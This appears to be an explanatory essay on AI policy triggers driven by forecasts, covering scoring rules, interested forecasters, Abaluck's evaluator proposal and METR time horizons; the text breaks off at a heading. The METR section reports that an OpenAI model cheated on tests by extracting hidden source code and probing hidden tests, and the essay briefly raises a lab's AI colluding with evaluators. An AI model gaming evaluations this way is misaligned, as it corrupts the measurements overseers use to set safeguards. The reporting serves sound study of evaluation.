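# Forecast-Triggered AI Commitments and the Problem of Interested Forecasters

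## What a forecast trigger is and how a forecaster can move it

A forecast trigger is a rule that starts an agreed action when a forecast passes a set level, called the threshold. In AI policy, the action might be a pause in training, a new safeguard or a release of money. The forecast is usually a pooled forecast, meaning one probability computed from the estimates of many people or models. The advantage of a forecast trigger is that it can fire before anyone gets hurt, while precautions can still help. The time between the firing of the trigger and the harm it should prevent is called the lead time. An evidence trigger starts the action only after an observed result, such as a test score or an incident. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described if-then commitments of this kind, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if its models turn out to have a certain dangerous capability.

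A forecast trigger is weak because some of the people making the forecasts care whether the triggered action happens. A developer's employee may lose money if a pause begins, and a campaigner may have spent years asking for one. Both are interested forecasters, meaning that they gain or lose from the triggered action, apart from any reward for accuracy. The size of that gain or loss is the forecaster's stake.

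Aid agencies already use triggers of this kind. The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF, 2025) reported paying out $147 million in 15 countries since 2020, once conditions had met thresholds agreed in advance. Its plan for cyclones in Cuba released $4 million on 24 October 2025, within four minutes of reaching the threshold and five days before Hurricane Melissa made landfall. Weather is an easy case, though, because meteorologists forecast storms all the time, each forecast can be checked within days, and no company with a product to release controls the measurements.

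The AI versions are mostly proposals. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes pausing frontier development when AI models with inside access to the laboratories forecast too high a chance of disaster. A regulator could also require a safeguard, such as developers screening their users, once a pooled estimate of epidemic risk passed, say, 1 percent a year. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for analysis that moved its own probabilities about AI past stated levels. Nick Beckstead, then on its staff, wrote that changed beliefs would redirect hundreds of millions of dollars in funding.

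Forecasts of the kind the hypothetical safeguard rule would need already exist. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if large language models reached several specified capabilities. No action depended on these estimates.

### The parts of a trigger

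A trigger starts with a forecast question and terms for its resolution, which means settling the question by what happened. The terms must be exact enough that two strangers would settle it the same way. In one of Abaluck's sample questions, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. Forecasters then estimate the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people, anywhere in the world, by June 2029, with access to the model as a necessary or substantial cause. If the question left out the date, the death toll or the causal clause, people would later disagree about the answer.

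A trigger also needs forecasters and a rule for pooling their answers into one number. The biorisk study recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59 percent of the specialists claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in only one of the two. The pooling rule might be the mean, the median or something more elaborate. If the trigger covers several dangers, the rule must also combine their risks. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure could be the highest of the separate risks.

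A trigger also needs a threshold and an action that follows when the pooled forecast passes it. The designers have to specify when the action ends, because a pause with no end condition amounts to a ban, and one that ends on a fixed date may lapse while the danger remains. Abaluck proposes lifting the pause when the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

Last, somebody may have the power to override a trigger by suspending, weakening or ignoring it when it has fired or is about to fire. The Future Fund kept much of this power. Its rules left every prize to its final discretion, with a panel of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) as a check. Beckstead acknowledged that the check was needed because entrants could reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that it had been a mistake.

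### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

Forecasters had reasons to misreport long before concerns about AI arose. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that weather forecasters could end up "playing the system" by focusing on how a forecast would score instead of on predicting the weather. He wanted a score that would give them no reason to do this.

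His answer was the squared error. For a yes-or-no question, write the report as a number r between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the square of the difference, and lower is better. A forecaster who reports 25 percent scores 0.5625 if the event happens and 0.0625 if it does not. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2. The version here runs from 0 to 1 and is exactly half of his.)

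Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p. Her expected score from reporting r is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. She controls only (r − p)², which is zero when she reports what she believes. Any other report, higher or lower, makes her expected score worse.

A payment rule with this property is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster whose best judgement is Q can't expect to score better by reporting anything else, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. They treat the score as a reward, so higher is better. Most later work, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, treats it as a loss, as the Brier score does. This difference in sign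 doesn't affect whether a rule is proper.

The guarantee holds only if the forecaster cares about nothing but maximizing her expected score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, points out that the standard theory assumes this, and gives the example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall that the mayor will rent if rain looks likely. This forecaster gains something from her report that the scoring rule doesn't account for.

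### Ten forecasters and a threshold of 20

A hypothetical panel shows how little it can take to move a trigger. Ten forecasters estimate the chance of some dangerous event, and a pause begins if the mean of their reports is above 20 percent. Their honest estimates are 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 23, 25, 25, 28 and 32 percent. The mean is 22 percent, so the pause begins.

Suppose one of the two forecasters who believe 25 works for a company that the pause would hurt, and she reports 1 instead. The total drops by 24 points and the mean drops to 19.6, so the trigger does not fire, even though nine of the ten forecasters told the truth and the panel's average belief is still above the threshold.

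This is shading, which means reporting a probability other than the one she believes, in order to move the trigger. Suppose the organizers pay each forecaster $1,000 minus $1,000 times her Brier score, and suppose for now that the pause does not change whether the event happens. That is a large assumption, since changing it is usually the point of the pause. She expects $812.50 if she reports her true estimate of 25 percent and $754.90 if she reports 1 percent, so shading costs her an expected $57.60.

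If the pause would cost her a $5,000 bonus, she gains far more by preventing it than she expects to lose by lying. A chance of about 1.2 percent that her report changes the result is enough to cover the expected loss. If she knows what the others will report, she can lie less. A report of 4 brings the mean to 19.9 and costs her only $44.10.

The squared error also makes small lies very cheap, which gives an advantage to forecasters who act as a group. If five colleagues each report 4.1 points below their honest estimates, the mean falls to 19.95, at an expected cost of about $1.70 each. None of the five reports would look odd to an outsider.

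The organizers could raise the payments. But to deter a single employee who has $5,000 at stake and knows the other nine reports, they would have to multiply the reward by about 125, and each honest forecaster would then expect to collect roughly $100,000 for answering one question. A different proper scoring rule would change these figures, but the expected penalty for any report short of complete certainty would still be finite, so a large enough stake would outweigh it. Developers can have far more at stake in a pause than an employee's bonus.

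Advocates of a pause can likewise shade their forecasts upward. Had the threshold been 25, the forecaster who believes 32 could have started the pause alone by reporting 63. When probabilities are low, forecasters have more room to shade upward than downward. If the trigger uses the mean of ten forecasts, someone who believes 25 can lower the mean by at most 2.5 points but raise it by up to 7.5.

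Risk aversion and discounting can also break the guarantee. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a rule that is proper for people who care only about average winnings need not be proper for people who dislike risk. Organizers can adjust the payments to restore honesty if they know exactly how a forecaster values money, but they will seldom know this. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds that a forecaster who discounts the future can have reason to misreport even under a strictly proper rule. Delay also makes the problem of stakes worse. If the score arrives three years from now and the employee discounts at 10 percent a year, her $57.60 penalty is worth about $43 to her today, while the bonus may arrive this winter.

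### Four ways to defeat a trigger

Shading is the best-studied way to defeat a trigger, probably because it is the one that the mathematics of scoring can address, but it may not be the most worrying.

A developer can move the forecast by shaping the evidence that forecasters see. Suppose the panel's mean of 22 reflects a worrying internal test, and each forecaster would have said three points less without news of it. If the developer keeps the test to itself, the mean is 19 and the pause never starts. Even a perfect scoring rule would not prevent this, because every forecaster still reports exactly what she believes, and the worse scores go to the forecasters rather than the developer. Abaluck expects that laboratories may try this and proposes heavy penalties for it, including criminal liability in some cases. Selective disclosure is harder to police than outright concealment, since a company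 can publish six reassuring results promptly and a worrying seventh one late.

Anyone who helps design the trigger can also get the result they want before the forecasting starts, by choosing the question, the pool of forecasters or the pooling rule. The biorisk study's question was about an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, and Abaluck's sample question uses a million. Both are reasonable choices, but raising the death toll in the question can only lower an honest forecast, which makes the trigger's threshold harder to reach if nobody adjusts it. Choosing the pool can also lower the forecast. If a designer drops the three highest forecasters from the panel of ten, perhaps on the ground that they are known alarmists, the mean of the other seven is 19.3.

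The pooling rule determines how far one false report can move the result. With the median in place of the mean, the honest panel's result is 22.5 and the panel with the false report of 1 gets 21, so the pause still begins. With the geometric mean (multiply the ten numbers together and take the tenth root), the honest panel's result is 21.2, and the same false report lowers it to 15.4. A forecaster who plans to shade her report therefore has a strong interest in which average the organizers adopt, and she can argue for the one she prefers on purely statistical grounds.

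Finally, the people in charge can let the trigger fire and then override it. They might say that circumstances have changed, that the forecasters misread the question, or that rivals abroad are not pausing. Some of these reasons will be good, so designers hesitate to remove the power to override. A commitment can also fail without anyone deciding to break it. FTX filed for bankruptcy while the Future Fund's contest was still open, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

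Shading is the only one of these four routes that a scoring rule penalises. A stricter rule may therefore push a determined company towards withholding evidence, rewriting the question or lobbying for an override, all of which are harder to see in the forecasts themselves.

### Shading and sincere bias

Now suppose the employee is sincere. She has spent years at the company, trusts its engineers, has heard many false alarms, and believes that the risk is 4 percent. When she reports 4, the mean is 19.9, the same as when she believed 25 but reported 4, so the pause does not begin.

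Rewarding honesty will not help here, because the forecaster is already being honest. A proper scoring rule, as Gneiting and Raftery define it, rewards her for reporting her own best judgement, whatever that is. If the evidence supports 25 percent, her expected loss is $44.10, the same as the deliberate liar's. The liar can weigh that loss against her bonus, but the sincere forecaster does not know she faces it.

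Enough feedback can correct a sincere bias. Brier compared 85 probability forecasts of rain with how often it then rained, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his probability scale. A rain forecaster can collect 85 results in a season, but someone who forecasts AI catastrophes may never get a single result and has to learn from lesser events, which may not call for the same judgement.

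An outsider who sees a forecast of 4 percent usually cannot tell whether the forecaster is lying or sincerely biased. People outside companies can be biased too. A campaigner who has thought about little except AI disasters for ten years may sincerely believe 60 percent, and her report moves the mean as far as a lie would. The distinction between lying and sincere bias still matters for design, because paying people to be honest works, at best, on those who would otherwise lie. Removing a forecaster from the pool, or limiting how far one report can move the mean, works on both kinds of forecaster, but it sometimes excludes or reduces the influence of someone who was right.

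### The rival remedies

Designers can exclude interested forecasters and lose what insiders know, or include them but give their forecasts limited weight. They can compensate a forecaster for her stake, as Boutilier proposes, or randomize part of the decision so that a forecast changes only the probability of the action. They can also wait for resolved evidence instead of using forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that safety policy should rest primarily on demonstrated capabilities. Or they can treat the forecast as advice and let an official decide, but interested parties will then lobby the official instead.

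## The case for acting on forecasts

People who want to act on forecasts argue that waiting for capability tests can leave too little time to prepare. A test can show that a model is dangerous only once the model exists, and by then the developer may have released it or used it to build the next one. Safeguards also take time to build. Suppose a developer needs six months to set up customer screening and a regulator needs two more to check it. If this work starts when a test reveals the danger, then for eight months either the public is unprotected or the model sits unused. If the work had started eight months earlier, when a forecast passed its threshold, the screening would have been ready by the time of the test.

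Abaluck adds that a test may measure the wrong thing. Many proposed rules respond to capabilities that a model has already achieved. He thinks these can be poor proxies for danger, or can appear only after some unmeasured capability has become dangerous. He also thinks that companies have too little reason to hold back voluntarily, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. A regulator would therefore need to make its own estimate of the risk and update it often. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* favors triggers based on observable results, but it likewise says that annual assessments will come too late to inform decisions if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

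### Abaluck's proposal

Abaluck wants a government agency, or an outside body under contract to one, to build several forecasting systems, which he calls evaluators, on top of frontier AI models. Each could read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier laboratory. To protect trade secrets, the agency would run the evaluators on secure machines with no outgoing connection and release only the probabilities and, for the regulator, sealed explanations. The agency would use models from several developers, who may be rivals of the laboratory under review, and would not tell the laboratories which ones. Abaluck hopes this would make it harder for a laboratory's own AI to collude with an evaluator.

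Each evaluator would independently estimate the chance of specific dangerous events within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the laboratory's current and planned research goes ahead. Abaluck's examples are a biological disaster and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Several horizons are useful because some safeguards take longer to build than others. Only the 12-month forecast could give enough notice for the screening that takes eight months.

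The regulator would follow the probabilities on a dashboard. Large laboratories would need authorization for any training run or release with a forecast risk above a set level. If the headline figure passed the threshold, frontier development would pause and human auditors could enter the laboratories. The pause would end only if something, such as a new safeguard or a reassuring audit, lowered the forecast risk.

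Abaluck chose AI evaluators largely because they can produce new forecasts frequently. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander put a question about the common cold to an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch. He got an answer in five minutes for $8, while a team of human superforecasters might have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars.

Before anyone relies on the evaluators, Abaluck wants the agency to test them against human forecasters. Until the evaluators match superforecasters, he would supplement their forecasts with less frequent human ones. Disasters are too rare to serve as tests, so he would use frequent events, such as flagship model releases or security incidents.

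Abaluck acknowledges that nobody has shown that models with inside information can beat public forecasts of even these ordinary events, or that they can forecast the precursors of a disaster, such as how much one AI model can speed up the training of another. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human, and Abaluck asks whether anyone could have forecast results like this. The evaluators would also have to beat superforecasters and prediction markets on the same questions. Even then, an evaluator could predict every benchmark score and have little idea how many people would try to make a pathogen.

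### How well AI systems forecast

Abaluck's own evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with people using Brier scores, where lower is better. The human forecasters answered its questions only in July 2024, so Abaluck could not compare them directly with the models of 2025 and 2026. He linked the two periods through Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, which both took part in six rounds between April and August 2025. GPT-4.1 was better by a steady 0.015, and he used this difference to put both periods on one scale. He picked the best model for each round by its earlier results, because picking the winner afterwards would favor models that got lucky. The newer models beat those of 2024 (p = 0.013). The best of them were about as accurate as the median member of the public, but worse than the superforecasters.

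A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made the stronger claim that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value here means only that the test did not detect a difference, which can also happen when there is too little data. The institute warned that its comparison with the superforecasters of 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

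Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are essential to how they normally forecast. Good Judgment has a stake in this argument because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. It also complained that models can copy market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with those prices. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price. None, including the superforecasters, did better after a correction for the number of tests. An evaluator judging an unreleased model would usually have no market price to copy.

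The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of the evidence up to May, treats earlier claims of parity as unreliable because most came from tests on questions that had already resolved, whose answers can leak into a bot's search results. On live questions, the professionals had won every comparison, but their lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead was 0.26 points in the summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

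That last result is for a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so Abaluck's agency couldn't improve its pooled forecast just by adding evaluators.

AI systems have also started to win tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had warned a few weeks earlier that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. Even so, the best AI systems now seem to forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people.

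Abaluck's trigger depends on conditional forecasts, in which his evaluators must predict what will happen if a laboratory goes ahead. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander reported that, according to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in the institute's tests about a year earlier. The staff thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they were working on a better measurement.

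An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead. Suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it without safeguards brings a 5 percent chance of disaster if it is dangerous and none if it is harmless, so the overall risk is 1 percent. But suppose the developer will test the model first, and will then skip the safeguards 90 percent of the time if the model is harmless and 10 percent of the time if it is dangerous. Most releases without safeguards will then involve harmless models, and the correct forecast of disaster, given a release without safeguards, is only about 0.14 percent. If an official took this figure as permission to skip the safeguards, the real risk would be 1 percent, about seven times the forecast. An evaluator with inside access would make a smaller error of this kind, because it could already see many of the test results that will decide the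 release.

Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One failure he cites is their forecast, in the summer of 2026, that AI had a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Some experts he spoke to don't find this record strange, because events with a 5 percent chance do sometimes happen, and because AI capabilities tend to rise together, so several misses may amount to one mistake. But if forecasters do tend to underestimate AI, a forecast trigger will tend to fire late, and its supporters criticize capability tests for the same fault.

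Alexander also shows how easily someone can dismiss an unwelcome forecast. He asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a verified US-China treaty to slow down AI, a cause in which his movement had invested heavily. They answered 1 percent and 2.2 percent. He decided that they were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted that he was rejecting them the first time they really challenged his worldview. He may be right about the treaty, but an official who dislikes what a trigger requires could make the same argument.

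### Choosing the threshold

Abaluck leaves the threshold for later work. He says that a 10 percent risk of extinction within a year would call for immediate action, and that even a modest existential risk could justify a shutdown. A simple rule from decision theory gives a starting point. Let p be the probability of the event if nobody acts, C the cost of acting, and D the loss that the action would avert if the event were otherwise going to happen. Acting averts an expected loss of p × D, so it is worthwhile when

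p > C / D.

Suppose an epidemic would kill 100,000 people and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, for a total of $1 trillion. Suppose also that screening the users of AI models would cost $2 billion a year and prevent half of such epidemics. With these hypothetical figures, D is $500 billion and the threshold is 0.4 percent a year.

The median expert's two estimates in the biosecurity study fall on either side of this threshold. At the baseline of 0.3 percent, screening averts an expected $1.5 billion and costs $2 billion, so the regulator should wait. At 1.5 percent, the estimate for more capable models, it averts an expected $7.5 billion, and the regulator should act. (Preventing half is generous at the lower figure, since screening AI users does nothing about epidemics that have no connection with AI.)

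A pause that cost $50 billion and prevented the same half of the harm would have a threshold of 10 percent, well above either estimate. Under this rule, several triggers are therefore better than one, with cheap safeguards starting at low probabilities and expensive ones at high probabilities.

The threshold also depends heavily on the size of the disaster. For an epidemic with a million deaths, as in Abaluck's sample question, the threshold for the same pause is 1 percent. For human extinction, with eight billion deaths, it is about one in 800,000. The rule is no longer useful at that level, because no forecaster can reliably tell a risk of one in 800,000 from one in 8,000. A regulator who applied it literally would seldom see a forecast low enough to let development continue.

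Interested parties can argue about C and D as well as p. A developer who persuades the regulator that the pause would cost $200 billion raises the threshold from 1 percent to 4 percent without changing anyone's forecast. An advocate can lower it just as easily by arguing that the pause would prevent more of the harm.

Abaluck acknowledges that his conditional forecasts don't supply D. A forecast of disaster if development continues shows that some action may be needed, but not how much a particular action would help. He thinks forecasts comparing different actions would in principle be more useful, but would depend heavily on the details of each policy. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives this as one reason why decision-makers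 have made little use of forecasts.

Finally, a low threshold guarantees false alarms. If a pause begins whenever an accurate forecast reaches 1 percent, 99 in 100 pauses will be unnecessary. The rule can still be worthwhile on average, because preventing one disaster would save more than the false alarms cost. But ten such pauses would cost $500 billion, with a 90 percent chance that none would prevent a disaster, so the officials who ordered them would have trouble showing that they had been right.

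### Speed limits

A threshold turns a gradually rising risk into a sudden decision. A regulator could instead limit the speed of development and adjust the limit as evidence comes in. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyzes such a policy. In its model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays the benefits. The company that decides how fast to scale may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about the harms or gain more from success than society does.

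In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator works out how far she would scale the technology in each period if she ran it herself, using only what she knows. That level becomes the company's cap, and it changes as she learns more. They prove that no other policy in the model has a better worst case for society, across everything the company might privately know and all the preferences they consider. Roughly, this is because the company is more eager to scale than society is, so if it stays below the cap, it must have found a reason for caution that society would share.

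They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, a cap of this kind is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. They extend the model to cover the other argument for slowing down, which is that it gives people time to build safeguards.

The speed limit is an attractive response to the problem of interested forecasters because the regulator never asks the company for a forecast, so the company has none to skew. But the model treats what the regulator learns at each stage as given, so it does not account for a company that hides a bad test result. The regulator also needs a basis for its own estimate, and Abaluck, citing Koh and Sanguanmoo, suggests using conditional forecasts to set the limits.

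### Conditional funding and markets

Funders can also use forecasts to decide when to release money. Nuño Sempere, whose group Sentinel makes weekly estimates of the risk of large-scale catastrophes, describes such a scheme in *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*. A funder might promise $100 million for the response if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage. If the funder also agrees to release the money as a trusted forecast of such an attack passes 5, 50 and 75 percent, work on the response can start before an attack happens.

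Sempere points out that such promises let funders cover threats they don't believe in. The expected cost is low when the attack is unlikely. Suppose an accurate forecast of the attack starts at 1 percent. Half of the forecasts that reach 50 percent should come true, so the chance of reaching 50 percent is at most twice the chance of the attack, or 2 percent. By the same reasoning, the forecast has at most a 20 percent chance of reaching 5 percent and a 1.3 percent chance of reaching 75 percent. If the funder promises $100 million and releases $10 million at 5 percent, another $40 million at 50 percent and the last $50 million at 75 percent, the expected cost is at most about $3.5 million.

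This calculation assumes honest forecasts. If the people who would receive the money can raise a forecast from 3 percent to 5, the first $10 million is paid out even though the danger hasn't changed. Sempere himself warns that people may be tempted to use forecasting as propaganda. They can ask leading questions, choose forecasters who already share their views, and collect probabilities from people who lose nothing by being wrong.

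He also warns against relying on a fixed list of threats. If funders spend heavily on defending against biological weapons, an attacker may choose something else, and the trigger will be tied to the wrong threat. He therefore recommends spending on general rapid response too.

Sempere would like 100 questions about the future of AI on the prediction market Polymarket, each with $1 million of liquidity (money available to trade against). Traders who distort prices lose money to anyone who knows better, if enough people are trading. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) explain that few such markets exist because few firms want to use them to insure against AI's effects, and because long-term contracts tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere. They propose that AI laboratories, technology companies and philanthropists pay traders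 to provide liquidity until the markets attract enough trade to sustain themselves. The prices would help students, firms and governments plan, but would not trigger any action.

The contracts that Fradkin and his co-authors propose would mostly be about wages and employment in particular occupations, and about AI capabilities. They say a good contract has an outcome that anyone can check and that is too large for a trader to manipulate, relies on a data source that will last, and interests enough people to attract trade. Questions about AI disasters meet these criteria poorly. Abaluck's sample question asks whether access to a particular model was a necessary or substantial cause of the deaths, and Fradkin and his co-authors reject contracts that depend on causes because nobody can observe them. They would also reject any data series that depends on one company's voluntary disclosures, which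 rules out many of the facts that a regulator would most want to forecast. Nobody could ever collect on a bet in a market on human extinction, as a reader noted in a comment on Sempere's essay.

Abaluck would combine markets with his evaluators, who would take public prices into account. Laboratories could also give employees money that they must use to trade on internal markets. Those markets would draw on what insiders know, but a pause would interrupt the traders' own work.

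### The humanitarian precedent

Sempere compares conditional funding to how aid groups prepare when a flood or hurricane is forecast, as a United Nations fund did in Cuba.

False alarms are easier to accept in such schemes. If a $4 million payment would avert $20 million of harm when a storm hits, it is worth making at any probability above 20 percent, even if nearly four in five payments turn out to be false alarms. (The $20 million is again hypothetical.) Families can still use most of what they receive after a false alarm, whereas a laboratory can't get back the months it lost to a pause.

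Floods and storms also recur, so forecasters can test their probabilities. Suppose they forecast a 1 percent chance of flooding on 100 separate occasions and no flood comes. The chance of seeing no floods would be 37 percent if the true risk was 1 percent, but only 5 percent if it was 3 percent, so after 100 forecasts they can start to tell the two risks apart. A river basin with many gauges can supply that many forecasts fairly quickly, while a regulator who issued four independent forecasts of an AI disaster each year would need 25 years.

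Meteorologists can still check a storm forecast after aid has gone out, because the aid doesn't affect whether the storm arrives. A pause in AI development is meant to prevent the predicted disaster, which makes the forecast much harder to check.

Weather forecasters also rarely have a stake in the payout. Even if a national weather office wanted its country to receive the money, meteorologists abroad could check its forecast against the same satellite images. Outsiders can't check a forecast about an unreleased AI model this way, because the company that a pause would hurt holds most of the evidence.

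## The case for waiting for resolved evidence

Supporters of evidence triggers argue that anyone can check a result. If a developer and a campaigner disagree about whether a model can solve a problem, they can run the model and find out, but they have no similar way to settle whether a risk is 19 or 22 percent.

A forecaster's opinion can't set off an evidence trigger. If the pause in the hypothetical panel of ten had depended on a test score, the employee could have reported any number she liked without changing the score.

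### If-then commitments

An evidence trigger also lets people who disagree about the future agree on a rule. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in his 2024 primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can accept the commitment because she thinks it will soon bring safeguards, and someone who thinks they are decades away can accept it because he expects it to require little more than some testing. With a forecast trigger, the two would be arguing about the number that starts the action.

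The idea is slightly older than the primer. Karnofsky had worked on it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and he credits the term to another paper. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. Nine of the policies had capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

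Karnofsky's main example is a model that can advise on weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The commitment applies if the model's advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if determined users can't get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer who can't meet these conditions must not deploy or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

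Nobody can test for this capability directly, because the experiment would involve making and releasing a weapon. As substitutes, Karnofsky suggests having novices try laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or quizzing the model on biology and chemistry, which is cheaper. A poor quiz score would be reassuring, since a model that can't answer the questions probably can't replace an expert. A good score would show much less, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. Anyone can check the score, but someone still has to judge what it implies about weapons.

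The RAND paper *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives two examples of observable triggers: AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Either would be a reason to reconsider plans that assume slow progress. But the paper warns against using such indicators as trip wires for an automatic response. It argues that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts will dispute what it means to reach one, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

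This is a large concession, because a trigger that starts only a reassessment leaves the decision to officials.

### Three readings of one model

METR's time horizon is the measure closest to RAND's first trigger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model would succeed half the time. METR runs the model six times on each task in its collection, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating success to task length. A regulator could require a safeguard once some model's horizon reached 40 hours, about a week of human work.

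In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it used its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Above a 40-hour threshold? |
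|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given | Yes |

For any threshold between 11.3 and 270 hours, whether the trigger fires depends on the rule about cheating. If horizons double every four months, the lowest and highest readings are about 18 months of progress apart.

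None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that steals an answer may or may not be able to do the task, but it has shown that it can get around the limits of a test, which may worry a regulator more. Under METR's usual method, a capable model that cheats a lot can look less capable than it is, so a developer who wants to stay under a threshold has little reason to train the model not to cheat before the test. METR also thinks its prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

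METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This inference was reasonable, but it was an expert judgment based partly on extrapolation, much like a forecast. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

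Readings can be imprecise even without a dispute about cheating. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had trouble finding an upper limit. When METR expanded its task collection in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human completion times for only five of them (METR, 2026). A March analysis by METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent, enough to turn a reading of 20 hours into 13.

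Developers can also affect the readings, even by accident. *how to game the metr plot* points out that the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell, contained only 14 tasks. Their topics were public, so a developer could train its models on similar tasks. A commenter replied that the evidence for exponential progress also includes six years of earlier data and similar trends in other datasets. That is a good defense of the trend, but a trigger depends on a single reading, which developers could still affect.

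The choice of tasks matters as much as the scoring. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents succeeded in October 2026 on an estimated 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. An eight-hour threshold would have been met by even the lowest METR reading for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not by OpenAI's internal figures four months later. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 percent success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long as those observed inside OpenAI and Google. He prefers the internal data because real work is messier than a benchmark, but a developer who wanted to delay a trigger would prefer them too.

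### Who can check the result

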